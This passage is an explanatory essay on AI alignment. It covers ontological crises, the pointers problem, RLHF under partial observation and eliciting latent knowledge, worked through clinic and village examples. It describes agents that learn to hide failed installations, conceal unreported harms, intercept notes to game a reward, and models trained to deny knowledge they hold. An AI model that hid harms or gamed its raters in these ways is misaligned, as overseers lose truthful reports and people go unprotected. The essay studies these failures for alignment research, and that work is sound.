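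Demski would prefer the agent to use whichever model people have good reason to believe tracks the thing they care about. A patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed he is more than his own. He believes that her estimate tracks the truth rather than his opinion. Ruth could come to trust the agent in the same way. Once she accepts that its "infection" variable tracks what she was worried about all along, the antibiotics have a utility, and the agent can use its better predictions.

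This makes Ruth's standards part of the specification, since she decides what counts as a more accurate model of something that exists partly in her way of thinking. It also requires the thing being tracked to exist.

### The happiness of ghosts

Suppose Anna wants the ghosts of her ancestors to be happy, but there are no ghosts. Nobody is there to be unhappy, and Demski thinks this simple version causes little trouble. He then makes the case harder in steps.

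In his next version, Anna gives pleasing the ancestors as her reason for being honest, working hard and not murdering her relatives. This is still manageable if her beliefs already determine how she would change her mind on learning that there are no ghosts. An agent that understood her well enough could act on the values she would have afterwards. In the hardest version, Anna wouldn't trust her own reaction. The news would leave her beliefs incoherent, and she would want to think carefully before anyone treated her first response as her real values.

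Demski lists three ways she might react. Suppose Anna has asked the clinic's agent to spend 20 units of her budget on offerings to her ancestors, tell her the truth about her illness, and arrange family visits. She has also forbidden treatment at night, when the ancestors are supposed to be resting.

| Anna's reaction | Honesty and visits | Offerings and the night-time ban |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps her values as intact as possible and drops the ghosts as their explanation | The agent stays truthful and keeps arranging visits | It stops buying offerings unless she values the ceremony itself, and asks whether the ban still matters to her |
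| She drops every value that she explained by ghosts, keeping pleasures such as beauty and dancing | It may lie to cheer her up, and stops arranging visits | It spends the 20 units on music and treats her at any hour |
| She keeps what she would have come to value anyway and drops what the ghost belief distorted | It probably stays truthful and keeps arranging visits | It probably lifts the ban, and decides about the offerings once she has thought them through |

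An agent could easily produce the result in the middle row by accident. If its programmers told it to delete every term of Anna's utility function that mentions a variable with no counterpart, it would delete her honesty as well as her concern for ghosts. The last row is the most sensible, but no formula produces it. Somebody has to judge which of Anna's values the belief distorted, and Demski says Anna needs philosophical help to do so.

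Unlike Anna, most real people have several motives for visiting a sick aunt, so removing the one that depends on ghosts would leave the others in place. Her case matters more as a warning that ordinary concepts such as "happiness" and "person" may turn out to be rough summaries of something more complicated, as "depression" may be. An agent with a much better model of the world might contain no variable that matches them exactly.

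### Carrying a utility function into a new model

The same difficulty can arise within one agent when it replaces its world model. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis. An ontology is an agent's account of what exists and how those things behave. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a set temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. De Blanc rejects defining goals by observations instead. Such goals would still apply after a change of model, but an agent could meet them through tricks like the taped photograph.

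*Ontology identification problem*, an entry on Arbital, a site that explains alignment concepts, describes two problems in designing an agent to maximise the amount of diamond. The designers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, or they may know exactly what diamonds are but be unable to find them inside the agent's model. Both problems apply to pain, since designers don't know what it is ultimately made of or how to find it in an agent's model.

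De Blanc's method builds a map from the new model's states to the old ones. For each new state $s$, the map $\phi$ gives a probability to every old state $r$ that might be its counterpart. The new state's utility is then the average of the old utilities:

$$U_1(s) = \sum_r \phi(r \mid s)\, U_0(r)$$

To find a good map, de Blanc also uses one in the opposite direction. Translating a state from the new model into the old one, predicting an action's result there, and translating the prediction back should give the same result as predicting directly in the new model. The same test should work starting from the old model, and translated states should predict the same sensor readings as the originals. He measures each mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

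De Blanc tried this on an agent that can move left or right in a corridor and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The agent believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand at the right end. Then it discovers the corridor has five. De Blanc's program started from random maps and improved them in small steps, but it sometimes got stuck on inferior ones. The best map from ten runs appears below with his goal and with a different goal scored using the same map.

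| New cell | Old counterpart | Goal: right end | Goal: old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or cell 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. The other goal becomes blurred because the cells in the middle look alike and the map can't reliably distinguish them.

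De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says he means it as a starting point. The method works only on models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. It doesn't cover an agent whose sensors or motors change, so it couldn't yet handle a change as simple as putting a camera in Boris's room.

Unobservable beings raise a worse problem, because De Blanc requires the map to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labelled. Suppose a fish is either comfortable, with utility 1, or in pain, with utility 0, and looks the same on every sensor either way. The agent has one switch, which changes the water and moves the fish from whichever state it is in to the other. The agent's new model also has two states, P and Q, which behave the same way. Matching P with comfort and matching P with pain both reproduce every prediction,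 so both maps have a mismatch of zero. If P is really comfort and the agent adopts the reversed map, it will press the switch and put a comfortable fish in pain.

Knowing about an action with a lopsided effect would break the tie. A painkiller, for example, turns pain into comfort and never the reverse, so only one of the two maps would predict its effects correctly. Designers who want an agent to keep caring about a hidden state should therefore make sure its models include such actions, or label the state in a way the agent can't discard when it upgrades.

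### Would the agent share our concepts anyway?

Translation would be much easier if different minds tended to form the same concepts, as researchers studying natural abstractions hope. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point to evidence that they often do. Babies learn new words from a few examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings beforehand. Neural networks seem to contain representations of many human concepts, and researchers have merged separately trained networks.

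Wentworth and Lorell also prove when a translation is certain to exist. Suppose Ruth and the agent make the same predictions about two temperature readings from Boris, taken an hour apart. Each of them explains the readings by some latent variable, and for Ruth this is "fever". Her variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: once she knows whether Boris has a fever, one reading tells her nothing more about the other.
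- Redundancy: either reading alone is enough to tell her whether he has a fever.

If both hold, "fever" is a function of whatever latent the agent uses, as long as that latent also satisfies mediation. Anything the two readings have in common must pass through the agent's latent, and that includes the fever, because Ruth can recover it from either reading.

No weaker condition on Ruth's variable would guarantee this, because the agent could use the first reading as its latent. That choice trivially satisfies mediation, and "fever" would then have to be recoverable from the first reading alone. The same is true of the second reading.

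The theorem is still useful when the readings contain some error. Suppose Boris is equally likely to have a fever or not, which is one bit of uncertainty, and each reading is right 99% of the time. One reading leaves about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the fever. If mediation holds exactly, knowing the agent's latent leaves at most twice that, 0.16 bits, so the translation is nearly perfect. Suppose instead that Ruth is judging whether Boris is in pain from two glances at his face, each right 70% of the time. One glance leaves 0.88 bits, so the bound is 1.76 bits, which is more than the one bit of uncertainty before any glance. The agent might still have a concept that matches Ruth's, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

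Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into two large bundles, which usually improves the bound. Two bundles of a hundred glances would reveal Boris's pain almost perfectly if the errors in each glance were independent. But if Boris habitually hides his pain, the glances all share the same error, and both bundles reflect his manner instead. Brain traces could also serve as observations. If pain left matching traces in two parts of a fish's brain, it might be a natural latent over those traces, even though no camera could detect it.

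The guarantee is therefore strongest for conditions that show up plainly in several places and weakest for hidden inner states. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that some sets of observations have no natural latent. They also say that agents still have to work out which words go with which latents.

A translation can also preserve the pattern in the evidence when the beings it refers to don't exist. Suppose Anna hears creaking upstairs and downstairs on nights when she believes her ancestors' ghosts are restless. Either sound alone tells her which kind of night it is, and given the kind of night, the two sounds are independent. Her "restless ancestors" variable therefore meets both conditions. The agent explains the same sounds by wind and loose shutters, so the theorem guarantees that it can compute Anna's variable from the wind. De Blanc's map would probably make the same match. An agent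 that relied on either the theorem or the map might keep mending shutters to calm the ancestors, even though there is nobody there to benefit.

*A Test Suite for Concepts* (June 2026) criticizes work on natural latents for returning to gases, dogs and trees and rarely dealing with fuzzy ideas such as friendship or goodness. It proposes a list of concepts for testing the mathematics, including balls, oranges, a particular dog called Fido, monogamy and consciousness. Readers' comments suggested adding unicorns, divinities, honesty and chairs, the last because chairs may have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. The post is a plan for future work and doesn't yet construct a latent for any of these concepts. Consciousness matters most for a care agent, but whether it is a natural latent over anything is unknown.

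### Caring only about beings that exist

Anna could say that she wants her ancestors to be happy if they exist. The agent would then multiply their welfare by the probability that they exist. Suppose that probability is 1%, and the offerings would raise their welfare by 30 points if they exist. The expected gain from the offerings is 0.3 points, so the agent spends the 20 units on Anna's medicine if that would raise her welfare by more than that. The same rule settles Dora's claim. It gives sensible answers whenever the only question is whether another being of a familiar type exists.

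Defining these beings is difficult when the agent's idea of what a being is has changed. If "exists" requires an exact match between the old concept and something in the new model, people with depression may lose their treatment because the agent finds only a cluster of symptoms. If a loose match is enough, the agent can count the wind as Anna's ancestors. The designers could also require that whatever matches be able to feel something. That would exclude the wind and keep the patients, but the agent would then need a reliable way to find feeling in its model, and feeling is the hardest variable to translate.

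Another approach is to keep several maps and weight each by how likely it is to be right. De Blanc suggests something similar, in which the agent starts with a probability distribution over many world models and a utility function already translated into each. For the fish, suppose the agent is 90% confident that P is comfort and 10% confident that P is pain. State P then has a utility of 0.9 and Q has 0.1. The agent prefers P by 0.8 instead of 1, so it still leaves the fish alone but gives its comfort slightly less weight. At 50% each, both states have a utility of 0.5 and the agent is indifferent between them. This is better than confidently hurting the fish, but it means the agent has no reason to help a fish in pain.

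More data won't necessarily show which map is right. Both fish maps predict exactly the same observations, so the agent could watch the tank forever without becoming any surer. Its probabilities for the two maps have to come from what people tell it or from assumptions the designers build in.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) identifies a related problem with AIs that form their own beliefs about the world and infer only a person's tastes from her choices. Such an agent might watch Anna burn incense, assume that she too knows there are no ghosts, and conclude that she likes the smell. The paper leaves open how an agent should update when the definition of a state of the world changes.

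Weighting several maps is the more cautious policy, because the agent's choices then reflect its doubt. Designers should pair it with Demski's requirement that a translation fail gracefully when no good match exists. In the clinic, that could mean continuing the present treatment and asking a person before withdrawing care. Setting aside Dora's 30 units for another week would leave Anna and Boris with less medicine, but Boris could die if the agent wrongly decided that he doesn't exist.

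### Signs that the agent has lost track of its beneficiaries

Spending on beings that don't exist can look like conscientious care when an agent keeps medicine ready for Dora, or mends shutters every night, and its own records show the beneficiaries doing well. An auditor can ask what evidence would make the agent stop. If it would keep buying offerings for ghosts whatever anyone found out about them, its concern no longer depends on whether they exist. Feeling sorry for a teddy bear is harmless by comparison, because few people would take medicine from a patient to give to the bear.

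Concern can also vanish when the world model improves. Suppose an agent built around Ruth's old books receives a modern medical model and stops treating Boris because nothing in the new model counts as bad-air sickness, even though his fever and the nurse's note are the same as yesterday. Designers can check for this by running the agent on the same cases before and after every change of model and looking for sudden drops in care.

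*A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) proposes a design vulnerable to this failure. It would train an AI on "Simulation Theology", a worldview in which human lives have value as sources of training signal and only an unobservable being may impose consequences. The paper concedes that if the AI came to doubt this worldview, the alignment based on it would weaken, and that the AI might conclude that its designers had deceived it. A very capable system might reject the worldview just because another explanation seemed simpler. An AI's concern for people shouldn't depend on a belief it might drop as its world model improves.

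The LessWrong wiki's entry on *ontological crisis* describes how serious these failures could be. An agent that kept pursuing outdated goals might, in the worst case, threaten humanity's existence, while one that could no longer make sense of the world would pose no threat. If an agent re-evaluated its preferences, people might notice and repair the change, or they might miss it until something went wrong.

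Before-and-after tests are most likely to miss a new model's errors about beings the agent can't reach, like Clara. If the model deleted her, or reversed the map for her pain, the agent's behaviour in the clinic would stay the same. The tests therefore need to include imaginary cases in which the agent can help her.

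## Learning the target from people who cannot see the beings

Designers who can't write down the right objective usually try to learn it from people. They can ask raters to score what an agent does, or watch how people act and infer what those people value. But the raters can't see Boris through a wall, and nothing people do affects Clara, so designers can learn little from either source about what happens to Boris or Clara.

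### Killings that stay out of the news

*The Pointers Problem* opens with an AI that shows a person pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but the person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks that world about the same as one without a genocide. Pictures from a few other worlds include mass graves, mostly in shots of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI concludes that people want to keep mass graves out of the news, so it prefers killings that go unnoticed.

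The person ranked the pictures honestly. More rankings of the same kind wouldn't help, because the next set of pictures would also leave out the killings that nobody filmed.

Having people rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures is an obvious fix, but Wentworth gives three reasons it can fail. People can't work out all the effects of an action, their world models may predict the effects wrongly, and some actions don't fit into those models at all, as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's. Waiting to see the results doesn't always help either. In a comment on the post, Wentworth imagines paying someone to etch his name on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. If someone removed the plaque at the last minute, he might never find out.

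Suppose the clinic's agent also sends medicine to outlying villages and can follow one of two policies. Policy P harms ten villagers and nobody reports it, while policy Q harms two, who both report it. A rater subtracts one point for each victim she knows about and assumes that anyone who reports nothing is unharmed.

| Policy | Villagers harmed | Reports | Rater's score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
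| P | 10 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | −2 | −2 |

Training on her scores favours P. It would also reward the agent for losing complaint forms or for moving its riskiest work to villages without telephones.

### Why watching people doesn't settle it

If the designers ignore ratings and watch Ruth at work, they will see choices that depend only on her estimates of how people are. Like the clinic agent's choices, hers can't show how much she cares about Clara. Even for Boris, whom she treats, her behaviour doesn't settle what she cares about.

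Let $O$ be what Ruth observes, $A$ what she does, and $Z$ the latent variables in her model, including Boris's illness. Her utility $u$ depends on all three. Now define a second utility function by averaging over the hidden states:

$$u'(O, A) = E[\,u(O, A, Z) \mid O, A\,]$$

Every plan Ruth could follow has the same expected utility under $u'$ as under $u$, because the average of these averages is the overall average. She would therefore make the same choices with either function. But $u'$ depends only on notes and doses, not on Boris's illness.

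Suppose Ruth thinks Boris is 90% likely to be ill if the nurse leaves a fever note and 10% likely if she doesn't. An untreated illness costs 10 points. Treatment always works, and it costs 2 points whether he needs it or not. Her $u'$ is then a small table:

| What Ruth observes | Treat | Don't treat |
|---|---|---|
| Fever note | −2 | −9 |
| No note | −2 | −1 |

Ruth treats Boris when there is a fever note and leaves him alone when there isn't. She might do this because she wants Boris to be well, or just because she dislikes leaving fever notes unanswered.

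The difference matters once an AI adopts one of these goals and can do things Ruth can't, such as intercepting the nurse's notes. If its goal is the table, it will intercept them, because each interception raises its best available score from −2 to −1. Boris then goes untreated, although he is 90% likely to be ill. If its goal is $u$, it will leave the notes alone.

Ruth would presumably refuse to intercept notes herself, and an AI could learn from her refusal. But the designers could add that action to the table and average over the hidden states again, and the larger table would explain the refusal too. An AI can still prefer "she wants him well" because it is the simpler explanation, as people usually do when they interpret each other. The designers supply that preference as an assumption, though, and the simplest account of Ruth's behaviour may well leave Clara out.

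### When raters see only part of what happened

Developers train most chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of the system's attempts at a task, a program fits a score to their choices, and training adjusts the system to raise that score. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) works out what this method learns if people see only part of each attempt.

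In their model, the full course of events is $s$, and its true value to the rater is $G(s)$. She sees only $O(s)$ and forms a belief $B(s' \mid O(s))$ about which course of events $s'$ produced it. She tends to choose whichever attempt has the higher expected value under that belief. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything, so it learns

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid O(s))\, G(s')$$

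up to a constant. This is how good the attempt looks to her, and training makes it as high as possible.

Lang and colleagues define two ways this can go wrong. One is *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows it, compared with another policy, if the rater overestimates it more on average and it also looks better to her. P shows deceptive inflation compared with Q because she overestimates P by 10 points and Q by none, and P looks better by 2 points. The definition doesn't require the agent to intend to deceive.

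*Overjustification* is the opposite problem. The agent reduces the rater's underestimate of its work, but does worse work to achieve this. Their example is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly hour with an adviser on last week's results, leaving no time to plan what comes next. In the villages, suppose a suspicious rater assumes four victims whenever she hears nothing. Policy R harms nobody but files no paperwork, so she scores it −4. Policy S spends part of the medicine budget on filming every visit, and three villagers suffer for lack of medicine. She correctly scores S at −3 and therefore prefers it to R.

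The paper proves that one of these failures must occur whenever training picks a policy that looks best but isn't best over one that is best but doesn't look it. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. For any policy, averaged over its attempts,

$$\text{apparent value} = \text{true value} + \text{overestimate} - \text{underestimate}$$

If the chosen policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than another, it must have a larger overestimate, a smaller underestimate, or both. Telling raters to be more suspicious therefore isn't a reliable fix, since it can move the agent from P to S. The failures would disappear if the rater knew exactly which policy the agent was following and reasoned perfectly, because she would then score P's silence at −10, but Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

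They also tested the theory on a simulated agent that installs software while a simulated rater reads its log. The agent can discard error messages. If the rater trusts a silent log too much, the agent learns to hide failed installations. In a second task, if the rater is too suspicious of silence, the agent learns to produce long logs she would rather not read. The agent switched behaviour exactly where the theory predicted in the first task, and with four exceptions in the second.

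### Crediting the score to what the rater believed

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early case with real people. Raters watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the raters thought it was grasping the ball and gave it a good score. If the designers knew what the raters believed, they could treat that score as evidence that people like grasping, and then reward real grasping.

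To do this in general, Lang and Forré describe each attempt by its features, the high-level properties a person cares about. Let $\lambda_i$ be how much of feature $i$ the attempt really contains, $\epsilon_i$ how much the rater believes it contains, and $R_i$ how much she values each unit. Then

$$\text{true value} = \sum_i \lambda_i R_i \qquad\qquad \text{rater's score} = \sum_i \epsilon_i R_i$$

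The designers know the scores, and we assume for now that they also know every $\lambda$ and $\epsilon$. They solve the second equation for $R$ and substitute it into the first.

P and Q can first be compared on one feature, "villagers harmed". The rater believes that silence means 0 victims and that two reports mean 2. She scored Q at −2, so $2R = -2$ and the value per victim, $R$, is −1. P actually has 10 victims and Q has 2, so P is worth −10 and Q −2. Q now ranks higher, although her original ratings made P look better.

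This works because the model has only one kind of harm. If the designers allow that she might feel differently about reported and unreported harm, her score for Q still gives $R_{\text{reported}} = -1$. But she never believed that any unreported harm had occurred, so $R_{\text{unreported}}$ has a coefficient of zero in every rating. It could be −1, or 0 if she minds killings only when they reach the news, or 5. Her scores would be the same in each case, but P would be worth −10, 0 or 50.

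Lang and Forré call what is left undetermined the *ambiguity*, meaning every change to the true values that the designers' assumptions allow and that would leave all the rater's scores the same. They prove that it disappears if every combination of features that can actually occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater believes she is seeing. If we write each combination as (reported harm, unreported harm), P is (0, 10). But the ratings so far cover only (0, 0) and (2, 0), and no weighted sum of those gives P.

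A single audit would be enough. Suppose it convinces the rater that three villagers suffered harm and told nobody, which is (0, 3), and she scores it at −3. Then $R_{\text{unreported}} = -1$ and P is worth −10, although she has never learned about its ten victims. A simulation can replace a real audit, so the designers can ask about Clara by describing a patient far beyond anyone's reach and asking how bad her suffering would be. But raters must sometimes believe that each kind of harm is present. If no evidence or story could make them believe a fish was in pain, the designers could not learn from their scores how much that pain matters to them.

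The designers can also remove the ambiguity by making an assumption. In one of Lang and Forré's examples, a hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The rater watches from below and can't tell the upper row from the lower one. Her feedback can't rule out rewards that differ between mirror-image positions unless the designers assume that she doesn't care which way up the scene is. For P and Q, the matching assumption is that a victim counts the same whether or not anyone reports the harm. Most people would accept this moral assumption for villagers, but the ratings of P and Q can't confirm it.

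A wrong model of the rater's beliefs can also distort the inferred values. Suppose there is one kind of harm, and the designers think the rater suspects five victims whenever there is silence, when in fact she suspects none. Her score of 0 for silence then seems to show that five victims don't matter, while her −2 for two reports seems to show that each victim lowers the score by one point. The least-squares fit to both scores is about −0.14 per victim. P still ranks below Q, but the agent would now harm a villager for about a seventh of the benefit that should justify it. If the designers had been wrong by only a tenth of a victim, the fitted value would have been −0.998. Lang and colleagues prove that small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values, provided the correct model leaves no ambiguity.

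In the researchers' software tests, a learner that knew the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF didn't. It failed in the fourth, where ambiguity remained. Ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attributed that success to luck.

Nobody can list all of a real person's features, so Lang and Forré suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model as the feature list. The designers would show the model only what the rater saw and fit a simple function that predicts her ratings from the model's internal activity. They would then show the model the full record and apply the same function. This fails if the model's activity reflects things in the evidence that she missed. In that case, the designers might prompt the model to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier snapshot of it with blind spots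 closer to hers. Lang and Forré call the proposal preliminary. It is unclear whether a model that imitates a person's answers also represents the world internally as that person does.

### Getting the agent to report what it knows

An agent that follows P may represent ten injured villagers in its world model. If it told the rater about them, she wouldn't need to guess what silence means. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows but its overseers can't see. Paul Christiano and colleagues set out the problem in 2021.

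In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) restate the central difficulty as a contrast between a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents, and a "human simulator", which reports what a person would conclude from the available evidence. Asked whether P harmed anyone, the translator says it harmed ten villagers, while the simulator says it harmed nobody. The two give the same answer whenever the overseers' evidence is good enough to reach the truth, so those cases can't show which kind of reporter training has produced. When the overseers are wrong, they mark the simulator's answers higher.

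There is good evidence that language models encode some knowledge that doesn't appear in their output. Harris and colleagues cite work in which a model's internal activity predicted whether a statement was true even when the model's text was misleading. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes experiments in which probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity, recovered right answers from "quirky" models while the models gave wrong ones.

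Lang and colleagues called the problem unsolved in 2024, and later work has mostly produced methods that succeed on particular tests. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One model tailored its replies to a female user but denied knowing the user's sex. The most effective way to draw out the knowledge was to write the opening words of the model's answer and let the model continue. *MechELK* (2026) locates knowledge inside a model, checks that it is more than a chance correlation, and brings it out without retraining the model. Its developers report that it found latent knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive.

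Harris and colleagues tried a method that suits unseen beings unusually well. They labelled each training example with a description of the rater, then gave the trained model a label describing a better rater than any in the training data. In one test, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right, and training gave it some reward for agreeing with wrong answers. Each label described how easily the rater was swayed. When a new label described a rater who couldn't be swayed at all, the model approved 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without labels. The results varied a lot, and in three of the nine training runs the model still tended to agree with the user.

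The other test trained the model on politically slanted articles labeled with their slant. Asking for an unbiased article then raised even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered only part of the loss.

In the villages, the designers could label every rating "this rater sees only filed reports" and then run the agent under the label "this rater sees every villager". Someone could check the result by visiting the villages. Researchers can also check a model's arithmetic, and Cywiński and colleagues knew the secrets in their tests because they had planted them. But if a model reports that a fish is in pain, nobody has a known answer to compare the report with. The model may also lack that information, if training left the fish's feelings out of it. Even if the model does report what it has learned, its concepts must be translated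 into human ones, which brings back the pointers problem.

### Inferring values that people have never shown

All of these methods start from a small sample of what people care about. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls predicting the rest the value generalisation problem. He doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, for example, but he has never had to show it. An AI that learned only from his behaviour would have to predict this value from other values. The more an AI can affect, the more such predictions it needs. Statistics about what other people want are least reliable for events that have never happened.

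He argues that the problem is easier than it looks because people value many things as means to others. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom either, since it would threaten health and bodily safety. He writes the value of an outcome $o$ as

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

where $r(o)$ is its intrinsic value and each impact is the difference that $o$ makes to the expected value of some other outcome $x_i$, according to the person's own beliefs.

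In his example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 40% to 10%. Being vaccinated is then worth $-1 - (-4) = 3$ to her, even if she puts no intrinsic value on it. An AI that records only which states she chooses might conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. If someone then invented a pill that prevented flu, the AI would have no reason to offer it to her.

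This kind of reasoning can extend concern far beyond what people have said they value. Ruth has never mentioned wells in the fisherman's village, but an agent that knows she values his health and that clean water prevents cholera can infer that she would value a well there. De Font-Reaulx similarly argues that we can tell people would hate an unprecedented catastrophe because it would destroy things they already value.

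However, the inference has to start from a basic value, and for distant beings we are usually unsure what that value is. Ruth's care for Boris could come from an intrinsic concern for Boris, for her patients, or for everyone. These concerns have different implications for the fisherman, but nothing she does in the ward shows which one she has. The scorpion is an easier case because nearly everyone wants to avoid being stung, while people differ much more in how much they care about strangers and fish.

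De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs, such as those of a smoker who would stop if he knew smoking was harmful. Suppose Ruth buys live fish for the clinic's kitchen and thinks there is a 2% chance that they suffer in the bucket, while the agent puts it at 70%. If she would value that suffering at −10, its expected value is −0.2 by her estimate and −7 by the agent's. The agent would hardly ever spend anything on the fish if it used her estimate, but using its own would mean overruling her based on a probability that neither of them can check.

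## Copying human sympathy into a reward function

Ruth keeps worrying about Boris after her shift, even though she can't see him and nothing at home depends on how he is. Some mechanism in the human brain produces concern for absent people, so designers could try to copy it instead of inferring people's values from their ratings or behaviour.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has spent years trying to work out the mechanism. He proposed an answer in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) and released a third version of the preprint in May 2026. His answer is a hypothesis, and he can only guess where in the brain the central part of the circuit would be. He is very confident about the basic machinery, but he calls the explanations of particular social instincts that he builds on it speculative and "oversimplified at best".

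### How a thought can trigger reward

Byrnes divides the brain into two systems. One includes the cortex and learns from scratch during a person's life. The other, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes specify. These circuits issue reward, the signal that makes thoughts and actions more or less attractive. Genes can't specify a reward for Boris's recovery, because the pattern of brain activity that stands for Boris forms only after Ruth hears of him. This is a biological cousin of the pointers problem, and Byrnes's solution has four parts:

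1. Innate detectors respond to rough signs of another person, such as a face, a walk, a voice or a touch. They switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag, a conspecific being a member of the same species.
2. A predictor learns which of Ruth's thoughts tend to accompany the flag. It can then switch the flag on by itself when she merely thinks of Boris.
3. The predictor learns only while the senses are picking up an actual person. At other times it keeps working but doesn't change.
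4. When the flag comes on, Ruth's attention briefly leaves the signals from her own body. The innate circuits then treat whatever feeling her cortex represents at that moment as the other person's.

In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes uses a spider to explain why the predictor has to come before the reward signal. Genes can build a circuit that punishes the sight of a big spider, but not one that directly detects a spider behind the sofa, because the two situations are alike only in what the person understands about them. If the brain generalised only after the reward signal, someone might at first expect the hidden spider to feel bad too, but no punishment would arrive. The brain would learn that hidden spiders are fine, and closing one's eyes would end the fear. With a predictor before the reward signal, the thought of the hidden spider brings real punishment, so the fear lasts.

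The same arithmetic applies to Boris. Suppose that seeing him in pain gives Ruth a reward of −10. When she first thinks about him from another room, she expects −8, because the two situations are similar. Each time she thinks about him, her expectation moves a fifth of the way towards the reward she gets. If the reward circuit responds only to sight, she gets 0, and after ten such thoughts her expectation has shrunk to about −0.9, so she has almost stopped minding even though Boris is no better. If an upstream predictor delivers −8 whenever she thinks of him, her expectation stays at −8.

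Like Byrnes's reward, Hibbard's agents respond to a model of the world rather than a picture. But Byrnes's reward trains a learner, which may end up pursuing something other than what the reward favors.

### Aliens and bubble tea

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes tests the idea with a thought experiment. An all-powerful being called Omega offers him a button that would vaporise a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, so far away that nothing they do could ever affect him. If he pressed it, his spouse would get a small bubble tea and nobody would ever know what he had done. He says he wouldn't press it, because the thought of the aliens suffering is itself a punishment, as real and immediate as stubbing a toe. An AI whose reward depends only on visible behaviour would receive no such punishment. Each time it broke a rule undetected and gained something, training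 would make it more likely to do so again.

Byrnes at first gave much of the credit to the third part of the mechanism, the pause in learning when nobody is present, but later decided that he had overstated its role. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he writes that pausing updates by itself produces things like phobias. The aliens are protected because the reward depends on the belief that they are happy.

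Commenters on the Omega scenario doubted that human sympathy is so dependable. One guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and attributed much ordinary good behaviour to the police and people's need for one another. Another pointed out that for most of history people lived beside slaves without objecting, and argued that concern for all sentient beings comes largely from culture and explicit reasoning.

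Byrnes agrees that kindness is far from universal. He thinks indifference needs no explanation, and gives the example of his own indifference to whether a tree has an odd number of leaves. In his view, compassion in some people is enough to show that a reward function can produce it. He also argues that moral movements draw on innate feelings, including compassion. This is a fair defence of the circuit as an ingredient. But if culture is mainly responsible for extending sympathy to strangers, an agent with a copied circuit and no comparable upbringing might care about Anna and Boris and feel almost nothing for Clara.

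### Friends, enemies and stakes

Two further settings determine what the flag does. One marks the other person as a friend or an enemy. The other is the jolt of physiological arousal that Ruth feels on seeing or thinking of the person, which tracks how important they seem to her and multiplies the reward. A rough formula, simpler than anything Byrnes proposes, is

$$r = g \cdot s \cdot a \cdot f$$

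Here $g$ is 1 if the flag is on and 0 if it is off, $s$ is +1 for a friend and −1 for an enemy, $a$ is arousal, and $f$ is how the other person seems to feel. If Boris seems to be at −20 and Ruth's arousal is 0.5, she gets −10. A patient she considers unimportant might produce an arousal of only 0.05, so the same −20 would give her −1. If she came to see Boris as an enemy and her arousal stayed at 0.5, his pain would give her +10.

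The product $s \cdot a$ is therefore a caring weight, but an unstable one. Byrnes suggests that when someone deplores Genghis Khan's massacres and then admires his leadership in the same sentence, they switch from seeing him as an enemy to seeing him as a friend.

The effect also depends on whether the other person is thinking about Ruth at the time. This gives four streams of reward:

| | The other person is not thinking about Ruth | The other person is thinking about Ruth |
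|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: she wants them to be happy | Approval reward: she wants them to like and admire her |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: she wants them to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Approval reward can also come from imagined reactions. Ruth can get a little by picturing how a friend would react if he saw her working late, and Byrnes thinks pride develops from this habit.

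### Five ways sympathy fails

*Social drives 1* lists five ways in which someone can suffer without triggering sympathy reward. Each one changes a term in the formula.

| What happens | Term | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
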